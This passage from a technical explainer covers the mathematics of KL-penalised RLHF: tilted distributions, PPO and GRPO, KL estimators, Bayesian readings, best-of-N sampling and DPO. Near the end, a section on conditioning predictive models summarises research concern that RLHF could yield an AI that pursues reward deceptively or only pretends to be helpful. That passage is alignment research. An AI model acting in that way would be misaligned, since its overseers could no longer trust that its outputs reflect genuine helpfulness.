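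Policy-gradient methods then maximise the average of R. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. The simplest version samples replies, computes R for each, and changes the weights to make replies with above-average R more likely and the others less likely. The gradient is the average of R(c, x) ∇log q(x | c). Because R depends on q, differentiating it adds a term equal to −β times the average of ∇log q, but this average is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The algorithm can therefore treat R as a fixed number for each reply.

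The modified reward also shows when training should stop, because at the optimum it is the same for every reply. There, q equals p_β, and log(p_β/p) is r/β − log Z(c), so R equals β log Z(c). For example, in the five-reply model at β = 1, reply E has a reward of 4 and a penalty of log(0.145/0.01) = 2.67, while reply A has a reward of 0 and a penalty of log(0.133/0.50) = −1.32. Both have a modified reward of about 1.33, which is log Z. Since every reply has the average modified reward, the gradient is zero.

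| Part of RLHF | Part of the tilt |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | Base model p |
| Reward model's score, in log odds | Reward r |
| Penalty coefficient | Temperature β |
| Arbitrary shift of the reward for one prompt | Cancels in Z(c) |
| Sum of per-token penalties | β log(q/p) for the whole reply |
| Average modified reward at the optimum | β log Z(c) |

### Clipping limits each step, not the total distance

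The three teams trained their models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has its own mechanism for discouraging large policy changes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. For a language model, each token is an action. Once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2.

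Clipping and the KL penalty both keep a model close to another model, so people easily confuse them. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping constrains how much the policy can change in a single update. Each update is compared with a recent version of the model, so the permitted range moves as the model does. For example, raising a token's probability by 20% in each of 26 rounds multiplies it by more than 100. The KL penalty compares the model with p throughout training, and it keeps growing as the model moves away from p.

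The KL penalty determines which distribution is optimal, while clipping affects how training approaches it. If a developer removes the penalty but keeps the clipping, the objective reverts to expected reward, and the tilted distribution is no longer its optimum.

PPO also trains a value function, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Subtracting this prediction from the observed reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. With a perfectly trained model, the prediction at the start of a reply would be β log Z(c).

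### Values of β and the first controller

| Work and task | Setting | Scale of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | KL target of 10 nats | Variance of 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive continuations | KL target of 6 nats | Variance of 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | β = 0.1 | Variance of 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | β = 0.03 | Variance of 1 |
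| Stiennon and colleagues, final models | β = 0.05 | Log odds |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | β = 0.02 | Log odds |

For the fiction tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose a KL divergence and let a controller find β. After each batch, the controller computes the relative error, caps it at 0.2 in either direction and adjusts β:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ), and new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

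If the target is 10 nats and the model has reached 12 or more, each adjustment raises β by 2%, the maximum. At this rate, β doubles after 35 adjustments. Because each KL limit has a matching β, the controller searches for the point on the reward–KL frontier with the chosen divergence. If rewards were normally distributed with a variance of 1, a target of 10 nats would give a β of at most about 0.22.

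They introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The differences are evidence of incomplete training. For a given reward model, p_β has only one KL divergence, so runs that had all reached p_β would have ended at the same value.

Stiennon and colleagues published the KL divergence that each of their models reached. Three runs with the same starting model and reward model ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. For normally distributed rewards, the optimal divergence is proportional to 1/β², so halving β should quadruple it. Here it rose fivefold. This is close to the theory but doesn't establish that the runs reached the optimum, because the formula gives these divergences only if the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.3.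 With a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 0.05 would be 200 nats from the starting model, and training would have stopped far short of it.

### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible reply. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in the fiction tasks number about 10¹¹³. Trainers instead sample replies from q and average some function of the two models' probabilities. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, popularised three such functions in a blog post:

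- k1 = log(q/p)
- k2 = ½ (log(q/p))²
- k3 = log(q/p) + p/q − 1

The first estimator follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. The second is biased, but only slightly when the models are close. The third adds p/q − 1 to the first. This term averages zero under q and tends to cancel some of the noise.

Their accuracy depends on how far apart the models are. Consider again a base model that answers "yes" half the time:

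| Estimator | Mean when q says "yes" 60% of the time | Standard deviation | Mean when q says "yes" 90% of the time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

Near the base model, k3 is about 36 times less noisy than k1 and has the right mean. By the time q outputs "yes" 90% of the time, k3 has lost its advantage. Tang and Munos (2025) compared the estimators on distributions over 100 outputs in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and found k3 the most accurate overall.

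### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an accurate estimate of a quantity doesn't automatically supply an accurate estimate of its gradient. Let k be any unbiased estimator. Changing the model's weights changes the value of k for each sampled reply, and it also changes which replies the model samples. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

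∇KL(q || p) = E_q[ ∇k ] + E_q[ k ∇log q ]

If developers subtract k from the reward, as in the original RLHF papers, the policy-gradient algorithm supplies only the second term. If they add k to the loss and let the software differentiate it, they get only the first term, because the software treats the sampled replies as fixed.

With k1, the first term is the average of ∇log q, which is zero. The second term is then the whole gradient, so including k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. In the loss, k1 only adds noise.

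With k3, neither term alone is correct. Its first term is the gradient of KL(p || q), the divergence in the opposite direction, because q cancels when −(p/q) ∇log q is averaged over q's outputs, leaving an average over p's. Tang and Munos show that k2 is an exception. It is a biased estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the right gradient if the model generated the samples itself and the loss treats each reply as a whole.

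This matters because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, usually puts k3 in the loss. GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value network. This saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. *DeepSeekMath* moved the KL term from the reward to the loss to keep the group comparison simple.

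The change alters the target. Tang and Munos show that maximising expected reward minus β KL(p || q) leads to

q(x) = β p(x) / ( λ − r(x) )

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the five-reply model at β = 1, λ is about 4.015 and the two optima are far apart:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.133 | 0.216 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.145 |
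| Optimum with KL(p to q) | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.662 |

The reversed penalty does not directly penalise boosting a rare reply, so the probability of reply E rises to 66%. The average reward is 3.02, but KL(q || p) is 2.44 nats, so the intended objective J is 0.57, lower than the untrained base model's 0.76. However, the reversed penalty preserves a minimum of variety. At β = 0.25, it gives reply A a probability of about 3%, compared with 0.0005% under the tilt.

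These figures apply when each reply is treated as a single choice. For replies of many tokens, GRPO applies k3 to each token separately, given the earlier tokens that q generated. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient does not correspond to any standard divergence between whole replies. Even a correct gradient for each token's own KL term would be incomplete, because an early token also affects the penalties on later ones. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for this effect, because each token's update then also reflects the penalties on later tokens.

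GRPO also usually divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Even with a correct KL gradient, the effective temperature for a prompt would then be β times that standard deviation, so prompts whose replies receive similar rewards would get a stronger tilt than the nominal β implies.

### Does the wrong gradient matter in practice?

Tang and Munos found that the effect of using k3 in the loss depends on how far the model is from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, once with k3 in the loss and once with the correct gradient. Both versions reached similar rewards at each KL divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the model stayed close enough to p for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, a case where the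 two models start much further apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the placements in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1 and trained only on replies from the current model.

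| Placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Wrong | Stable, lower scores |

The algebra suggests why k3 in the reward fails so badly. Subtracting the full gradient's first term leaves the gradient of KL(q || p) − KL(p || q). Training can lower this difference by increasing KL(p || q), which, as in the yes/no example, can grow without limit while KL(q || p) stays small. The penalty then acts as an unlimited bonus for no longer giving replies that the base model would give.

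The comparison between the two stable placements is less clear-cut. Shah and colleagues report that, at β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also outperformed adding it to the loss alone.

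Correct gradients look like the better default, but some of their advantage could reflect the strength of the penalty. The same β restrains the model by different amounts under the two penalties, as the five-reply example shows, and lower values of β gave better scores under both. Shah and colleagues measured the entropy and forward KL of the trained models but could not explain the gap with these measurements. They also computed rewards by checking answers, so the size of the gains may not carry over to RLHF with a learned reward model.

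Large training runs often generate replies with a version of the model that is several updates old, and none of the four placements then gives a correct gradient. In such runs on an arithmetic game, Shah and colleagues found that training was unstable without a penalty. Either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept it stable despite the inexact gradient, with β at only 0.005.

### Current practice

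Developers have largely abandoned the adaptive controller. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a set of slides covering work up to mid-2026, describes a return to small, fixed values of β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models. The TRL library once included a version of the controller but has since removed it. Open-instruct, a training library from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

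The reasons for dropping the KL penalty are partly practical. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and to save memory, since the penalty requires keeping a copy of the reference model. Lambert reports that, among recent large models, GLM-5 was trained without the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's team tested a small penalty on TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β = 0 in the final recipe.

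These examples mostly concern agents and tasks with checkable answers, which a later section covers. The penalty remains common in RLHF with a learned reward model, according to Lambert's textbook. The examples also come from developers who publish their methods, so they don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in their current models.

In long tasks with many tool calls, developers now worry more about a mismatch between the model that generates the replies and the one trained on them. Lambert describes new methods that exclude tokens to which the two models assign probabilities that differ too much. Like clipping, these methods stabilise the updates, but they don't keep the final model close to p.

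### Where training departs from the tilt

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective is the tilted distribution p_β. RLHF therefore produces p_β for every prompt if the KL penalty uses the original p throughout, the gradient is correct, the network can represent any distribution, and training runs to convergence. Real training falls short of these conditions in several ways.

The same network handles every prompt, so training on one kind of request can change its behaviour on another. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, did not fix this and sharply reduced the reward. The larger penalty probably failed to help because it measures divergence only on the prompts used in training. Adding a term that rewards the model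 for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text worked better. The standard InstructGPT models are trained with that term, so their objective is not the plain KL-regularised one.

**Early stopping.** In an idealised form of training, each reply's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its modified reward minus the current average. If training starts from q = p, the model at every time t is a tilted distribution with temperature β/(1 − e^(−βt)). Stopping early would then have the same effect as choosing a larger β. Even with no penalty, the model at time t would be a tilted distribution, with temperature 1/t.

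Ordinary gradient steps don't follow this path, because they also scale with how often the model gives each reply. Suppose the five-reply model has one adjustable score per reply. At the start of training, the gradient for C's score is 0.15 × (2 − 0.76) = 0.186, while for E's it is 0.01 × (4 − 0.76) = 0.032. C's score therefore rises almost six times as fast as E's, although E has twice the reward. If training stops early, the model will tend to favour good replies that were already common over better ones that were rare.

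**Limited exploration.** Training can reinforce only the replies that the model samples. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 replies to about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt. If the probability of the best reply to a prompt stays at 1% throughout training, eight samples will miss it 92% of the time. The problem is less severe than this figure implies, because the network can also learn general habits from other prompts. But the formula for p_β covers every possible reply, including those that no training run will sample.

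The target distribution p_β can change during training. When Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons during training, they refitted the reward model 19 times, and each refit changed r and therefore p_β. Resetting the reference model also changes p_β, because it changes p. As the previous section showed, four rounds at β = 1 can have the same target as one round at β = 0.25, so with resets β alone no longer identifies the target. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

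Even if a model matched p_β perfectly, its outputs would follow that distribution only if users sampled from it without adjustment. In their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most likely next token. Labellers therefore judged only one summary per post, however varied the trained distribution was.

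## The proposal to read the objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is a way of updating a belief on evidence, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for understanding it. Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. It multiplies that probability by the likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior. The tilt formula has the same form:

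| Bayes' rule | Reward tilt |
|---|---|
| Prior | Base model p(x) |
| Likelihood | exp(r(x)/β) |
| Probability of the evidence | Normalising constant Z |
| Posterior | Tilted distribution p_β(x) |

A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the derivation needs rewards of zero or less. Any reward with an upper bound will do, because subtracting that bound from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

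If a judge accepts each output x of the base model with probability exp(r(x)/β), the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution p_β. Subtracting 4 from each reward in the five-reply model gives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the judge accepts A 1.8% of the time, B 5.0%, C 13.5%, D 36.8% and E always. The judge accepts 6.9% of the base model's replies overall, and 14.5% of the accepted replies are E, which is its share under p_β. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

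The Bayesian reading also explains why tilts add up, since the posterior from one update can serve as the prior for the next. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the idea to a model's whole development, treating each stage of training as conditioning the model on further evidence about what people want.

### Training as variational inference

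Let O be the event that the judge accepts. Its log-probability is

log P(O) = log Σ_x p(x) exp(r(x)/β) = log Σ_x q(x) [ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x) ]

The last expression is the logarithm of an average under q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log P(O) ≥ E_q[ r(x)/β + log p(x) − log q(x) ] = E_q[r(x)]/β − KL(q || p)

The right side is J(q)/β. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound because it cannot exceed the log-probability of the evidence, log P(O). The gap between the two sides is KL(q || p_β), which also appeared in the optimality proof. In the example, log P(O) is −2.67. The bound is −2.71 for the model that gives all five replies equally often and −4.61 for the model that always gives reply E.

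Variational inference approximates a posterior by searching a manageable family of distributions for the one with the highest evidence lower bound. In fine-tuning, the family consists of every distribution the network can represent.

Korbak and colleagues take this derivation from control as inference, a framework that Levine surveyed in a 2018 tutorial. In this framework, the aim is to infer which actions were probably taken, given that the outcome was optimal, instead of searching for the actions that earn the most reward. The KL control methods described earlier belong to this family, and so does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour. If the base model gives every output the same probability, KL(q || p) is a constant minus the entropy of q, so penalising it is equivalent to adding that bonus. Korbak points out that, in practice, most maximum-entropy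 algorithms revise their target as their estimates of future reward change, while KL-regularised fine-tuning has one fixed target over whole texts.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

For Korbak and colleagues, the main practical advantage of their view is that it splits the work into two steps. Developers first choose a target distribution (modelling), then find a way to sample from it (inference). As the first section noted, either step can fail even if the other succeeds.

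The target does not have to be an exponential tilt, either. If a dialogue system must never curse, the developer can give every text with a curse word a probability of zero and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

They also make the stronger claim that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, as the gibberish in the first section showed, and that divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. The second point rests on generative distributional control (GDC), a method Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) introduced in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*.

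GDC starts from averages that the developer wants the outputs to have. For example, half of all generated biographies should be about women. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, the target is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It has the form

target(x) ∝ p(x) exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … )

where each φ measures one feature of the text. With a single feature, this is the reward tilt with λ = 1/β. The developer doesn't choose λ, however. The algorithm samples from the base model, weights each sample by the exponential factor, and adjusts the λs until the weighted averages match the requirement. The base model in the biography experiment wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Reaching 50% means multiplying the odds by 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is log 12.5 = 2.53 and the matching β is about 0.40.

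GDC then trains the network to minimise the forward KL, KL(target || q). It samples texts, weights each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model that produced it, and raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight. Texts that the model produces too rarely therefore get large weights.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) show in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this isn't reward maximisation, although it resembles reinforcement learning with the weight as the reward. Let P(x) be the target before rescaling. The average of P(x)/q(x) under q is Σ P(x), which is the same for every q that covers the target, so there is nothing to maximise. Reinforcement learning techniques still transfer. Subtracting that constant from the weights, as policy-gradient methods subtract the average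 reward, made GDC more stable and more sample-efficient.

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which every text had to contain a given word, touch on a topic or satisfy a classifier. They compared GDC with plain reward maximisation and with PPO plus a KL penalty, the method of Ziegler and colleagues. Plain reward maximisation soon satisfied the requirement but moved very far from GPT-2. PPO with the penalty reached slightly higher reward than GDC but was less stable and produced less varied text. When the requirement was "very positive" text, one sentence made up 4,418 of the 10,000 samples from PPO with the penalty, and another made up 3,560.

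GDC's output stayed varied but did not fully reach the targets. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, short of the 50% target. In a test with four requirements at once, the share about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, against a target of 40%, while the shares about business people and athletes ended close to their targets of 10%.

These results support the distinction between target and approximation better than they support the claim about what makes the method succeed. With a pass/fail reward, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps all passing texts in the base model's proportions. Two sentences could make up 80% of the optimum's output only if they already dominated GPT-2's positive texts, and GDC's far more varied samples make that very unlikely. PPO therefore did not reach its target. But by Korbak and colleagues' theorem, PPO with a KL penalty also minimises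 a divergence, so a method of the kind they credit with success failed here. GDC and PPO also differ in their targets, the direction of the KL and the training algorithm, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to any one of these.

The first half of the argument has weakened since 2022, because many of the reasoning models that Lambert describes were trained without the KL penalty. But their problems need only one right answer, so the penalty may still be needed where variety matters. A later section covers the dispute over whether collapse onto a few good outputs is a fault.

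### Sampling from the target without training

The target distribution is defined separately from the method used to reach it, so developers can sample from it without changing any weights. The simplest way is rejection sampling, with the imaginary judge's decision determining whether each output is kept. The program draws an output from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. Accepted outputs follow p_β exactly. In the five-reply model, this takes about 14 draws per accepted reply at β = 1 and 93 at β = 0.25. With a real language model and a strong tilt, the number of draws can be extremely large.

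Importance resampling draws a fixed number of outputs, N, gives each a weight of exp(r(x)/β), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It doesn't require knowing the highest possible reward, but the distribution of its output approaches p_β only as N grows. With four draws from the five-reply model, reply E is among them only 3.9% of the time, so the procedure returns it at most that often, compared with 14.5% under p_β.

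Best-of-N sampling always picks the highest-reward output in the pool. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that the base model produces an output with a reward no higher than that of x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it produces one with a strictly lower reward. Then

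P(best-of-N returns x) = F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N

because all N draws must be no better than x, and at least one must be x itself. For four draws, the result differs clearly from the tilt with the same KL divergence:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Best of 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Tilt with the same KL divergence | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

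Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most N, so reply E's probability cannot exceed 4%. It also lowers reply A's probability more than the tilt does, because A is chosen only when all four draws are A. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so squaring them has no effect, whereas it raised E's share under the tilt to 99.6%. This is an advantage when a reward model ranks outputs well but exaggerates the gaps between them.

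Best-of-N has its own Bayesian reading. If the base model almost never produces the same output twice, choosing the best of N is equivalent to drawing one output and conditioning on N − 1 further draws all scoring lower. The likelihood of that event is F(x)^(N−1), so best-of-N is a tilt at β = 1 in which the reward is (N − 1) log F(x). Its KL divergence follows from this. The normalising constant is 1/N, so

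KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log F under best-of-N)

The F of the winning output is the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore log N − (N − 1)/N.

For models that can repeat outputs, the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. For long texts, where any one output is very unlikely, the formula is accurate as long as N isn't too large.

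Best-of-N cannot move far from the base model, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one of their fiction tasks would take about 60,000 draws per prompt.

### Steering an output while the model writes it

All three methods wait until an output is complete before judging it. Sequential Monte Carlo saves effort by comparing unfinished outputs. It runs N of them in parallel and pauses at certain points to drop some and duplicate others, with probabilities that depend on their weights. The right weights come from the soft value function,

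V(s) = log E_p[ exp(future reward/β) ]

where s is the unfinished output and the average is over the ways the base model might complete it. If the reward comes only at the end, a step that raises V by log 2 doubles the output's weight. As N grows, the weighted outputs approach p_β.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, applied this to agents, language models that complete tasks over many steps. They wanted to improve models that are available only through an online interface, so that outsiders can't fine-tune them directly by reinforcement learning. They left the agent alone and trained a separate network of 8 or 11 billion parameters to estimate how much reward was still to come. Their tasks involved shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), doing science experiments in a text-based world (SciWorld) and crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft):

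| Task | Agent | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo, N = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over one attempt comes from having 15 attempts to choose from, and steering usually adds a smaller amount. In the last row, steering makes the result worse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's attempts at TextCraft were so short and uniformly good that the value network had little variety to learn from and discarded some promising attempts.

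On SciWorld, Agentic Monte Carlo overtook the published GRPO results for the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model once it used 25 attempts per task. It avoids fine-tuning the agent, but the user has to run 25 attempts for every task.

The scores are evidence that the method is useful, but they don't show that it samples from p_β. In these tests Hwang and colleagues kept the highest-reward attempt of the 15, which favours high rewards more than sampling from the posterior would. They also trained the network to predict the average future reward, which is simpler than V but undervalues an unfinished attempt with a small chance of a very high reward. They report that this shortcut performed well compared with the exact version, which takes more compute.

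### Where the analogy is weak

Evidence in Bayesian inference is ordinarily observed, but in fine-tuning it is the assumption that an output is optimal, and the reward function defines how probable that is for each output. Some rewards do give a meaningful probability. For example, if a well-calibrated classifier gives the probability that a text is inoffensive, the logarithm of that probability is a log-likelihood. Most rewards have no such meaning. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the overall probability that an output is optimal is arbitrary too.

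The choice of scale can matter a great deal. In their sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier's log odds as the reward. At β = 1, this multiplies the probability of a text rated 99.97% positive, relative to one rated 90% positive, by about 370, the ratio of their odds. If the reward were the log-probability, the factor would be 0.9997/0.9, or about 1.11. Conditioning on a text being positive gives little reason to prefer near-certainty to high confidence, but the log-odds reward strongly favours texts with extreme ratings, such as the gibberish that the model learned to produce.

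The temperature β is a second difficulty, because Bayes' rule has no such setting. In terms of the imaginary judge, β = 1/k means that k judges with the same standards must all accept the output independently. InstructGPT's value of 0.02 is like counting each judgement 50 times. Resetting the reference model has a similar effect, because each round counts the same evidence again. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues concede that β is a setting "without a clear meaning". GDC avoids the problem because the required averages determine λ, but somebody has to choose those averages.

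The equivalence also concerns only the optimum, so a model partway through training need not be the posterior for any β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not explain a related finding. Bai and colleagues, who trained an assistant with RLHF in 2022, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

The Gaussian law from the five-output section partly explains the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed, the tilted distributions gain exactly σ√(2 KL) in reward, so a training run that passes close to them would show this relation. But the relation alone is weak evidence that a run does so, because along almost any smooth path away from the base model, reward at first grows in proportion to the distance travelled and the KL divergence grows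 in proportion to the square of that distance.

For instance, if we mix a small share of a model that gives all replies equally often into the five-reply model, the reward also rises with the square root of the KL divergence, but with a slope of 0.83, compared with 1.30 for the tilt. A better test would therefore compare the measured slope with σ√2, which requires knowing how widely rewards vary under the base model. A straight line would be more informative if it continued far from the base model.

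### Predictive models and the conditioning hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the Bayesian reading to safety. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text the world would produce. A user could get help from such a model by conditioning it on the right circumstances, for example that a careful human researcher wrote the text. Unlike a prompt, which can specify the opening words, a reward can specify a condition that the whole output must meet, such as "the camera image contains a cat".

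The RLHF conditioning hypothesis, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor. They consider it plausible but uncertain, and worry that RLHF might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the theorem of Korbak, Perez and Buckley holds in practice. They recommend using the logarithm of a human's probability estimate as the reward, or at least a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

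They doubt, though, that an explicit penalty makes much difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. They cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the penalty increased the reward model's score at a given divergence without improving the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover early stopping, but they suspect that either method may be enough in practice. They also point out that fine-tuned models often lose variety in ways that the exact posterior would not, so the models may differ from it in other ways too.

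Even if the model matches p_β perfectly, the condition could be ambiguous. A model rewarded for helpfulness might have learned to predict a very helpful AI or an AI that is pretending to be helpful, and both could produce the same text during training. The theorem describes only how often each output appears for the prompts in the objective, so it does not determine what computation produces those outputs or what the network will do with prompts unlike its training prompts. Korbak accepts this restriction in the thesis, which treats conditioning "in the limit" as a mathematical result and the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as a separate, stronger claim about trained models.

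## Direct preference optimisation: solving the tilt formula for the reward

The tilt formula gives the optimal model for any reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward that makes a given model optimal. Their method, DPO, fits a language model directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

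### The derivation

Take logarithms of the tilt formula for a prompt c and solve for the reward:

r(c, x) = β log( q(x | c) / p(x | c) ) + β log Z(c)

Nobody can compute Z(c) for a real language model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Write logistic(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability that people prefer x to y is logistic(r(c, x) − r(c, y)). Both rewards contain β log Z(c), so it cancels:

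P(people prefer x to y) = logistic(β h), where h = log( q(x | c) / p(x | c) ) − log( q(y | c) / p(y | c) )

The quantity h is the amount by which fine-tuning has shifted the log-odds of x against y. If x is the reply that the labeller chose, the loss for that comparison is

−log logistic(β h)

This is the loss that trains an ordinary reward model, with β log(q/p) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(q/p) the implicit reward and prove that it can represent any reward function, up to the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Training only requires computing the probabilities of two stored replies under q and p, so the model doesn't have to generate replies during training.

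### One pair of replies

Replies B and C in the five-reply model have rewards of 1 and 2, so people prefer C with probability logistic(1) = 0.731. Before training, q equals p and h is zero, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693.

At β = 1, the tilt raises C's probability from 0.15 to 0.294 and lowers B's from 0.30 to 0.216. Their implicit rewards are log(0.294/0.15) = 0.67 and log(0.216/0.30) = −0.33. Each is the true reward minus log Z, where log Z = 1.33. The two implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, so the model now predicts the right preference probability, and the average loss is 0.582, the lowest possible.

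The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β × logistic(−β h) × ( ∇log q(x | c) − ∇log q(y | c) )

A training step therefore raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected reply. The weight, logistic(−β h), is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, so comparisons the model predicts badly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

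In the example, every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5. At the optimum, the 73.1% of comparisons that favour C have a weight of 0.269, and the 26.9% that favour B have a weight of 0.731. Multiplying share by weight gives 0.197 for both groups, so their opposing pushes on h cancel. Training settles at a finite h only because some labellers chose B.

### What the equivalence with RLHF requires

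Rafailov and colleagues assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are finite, even if real preferences do not follow the model. In that case, both methods make the same approximation error.

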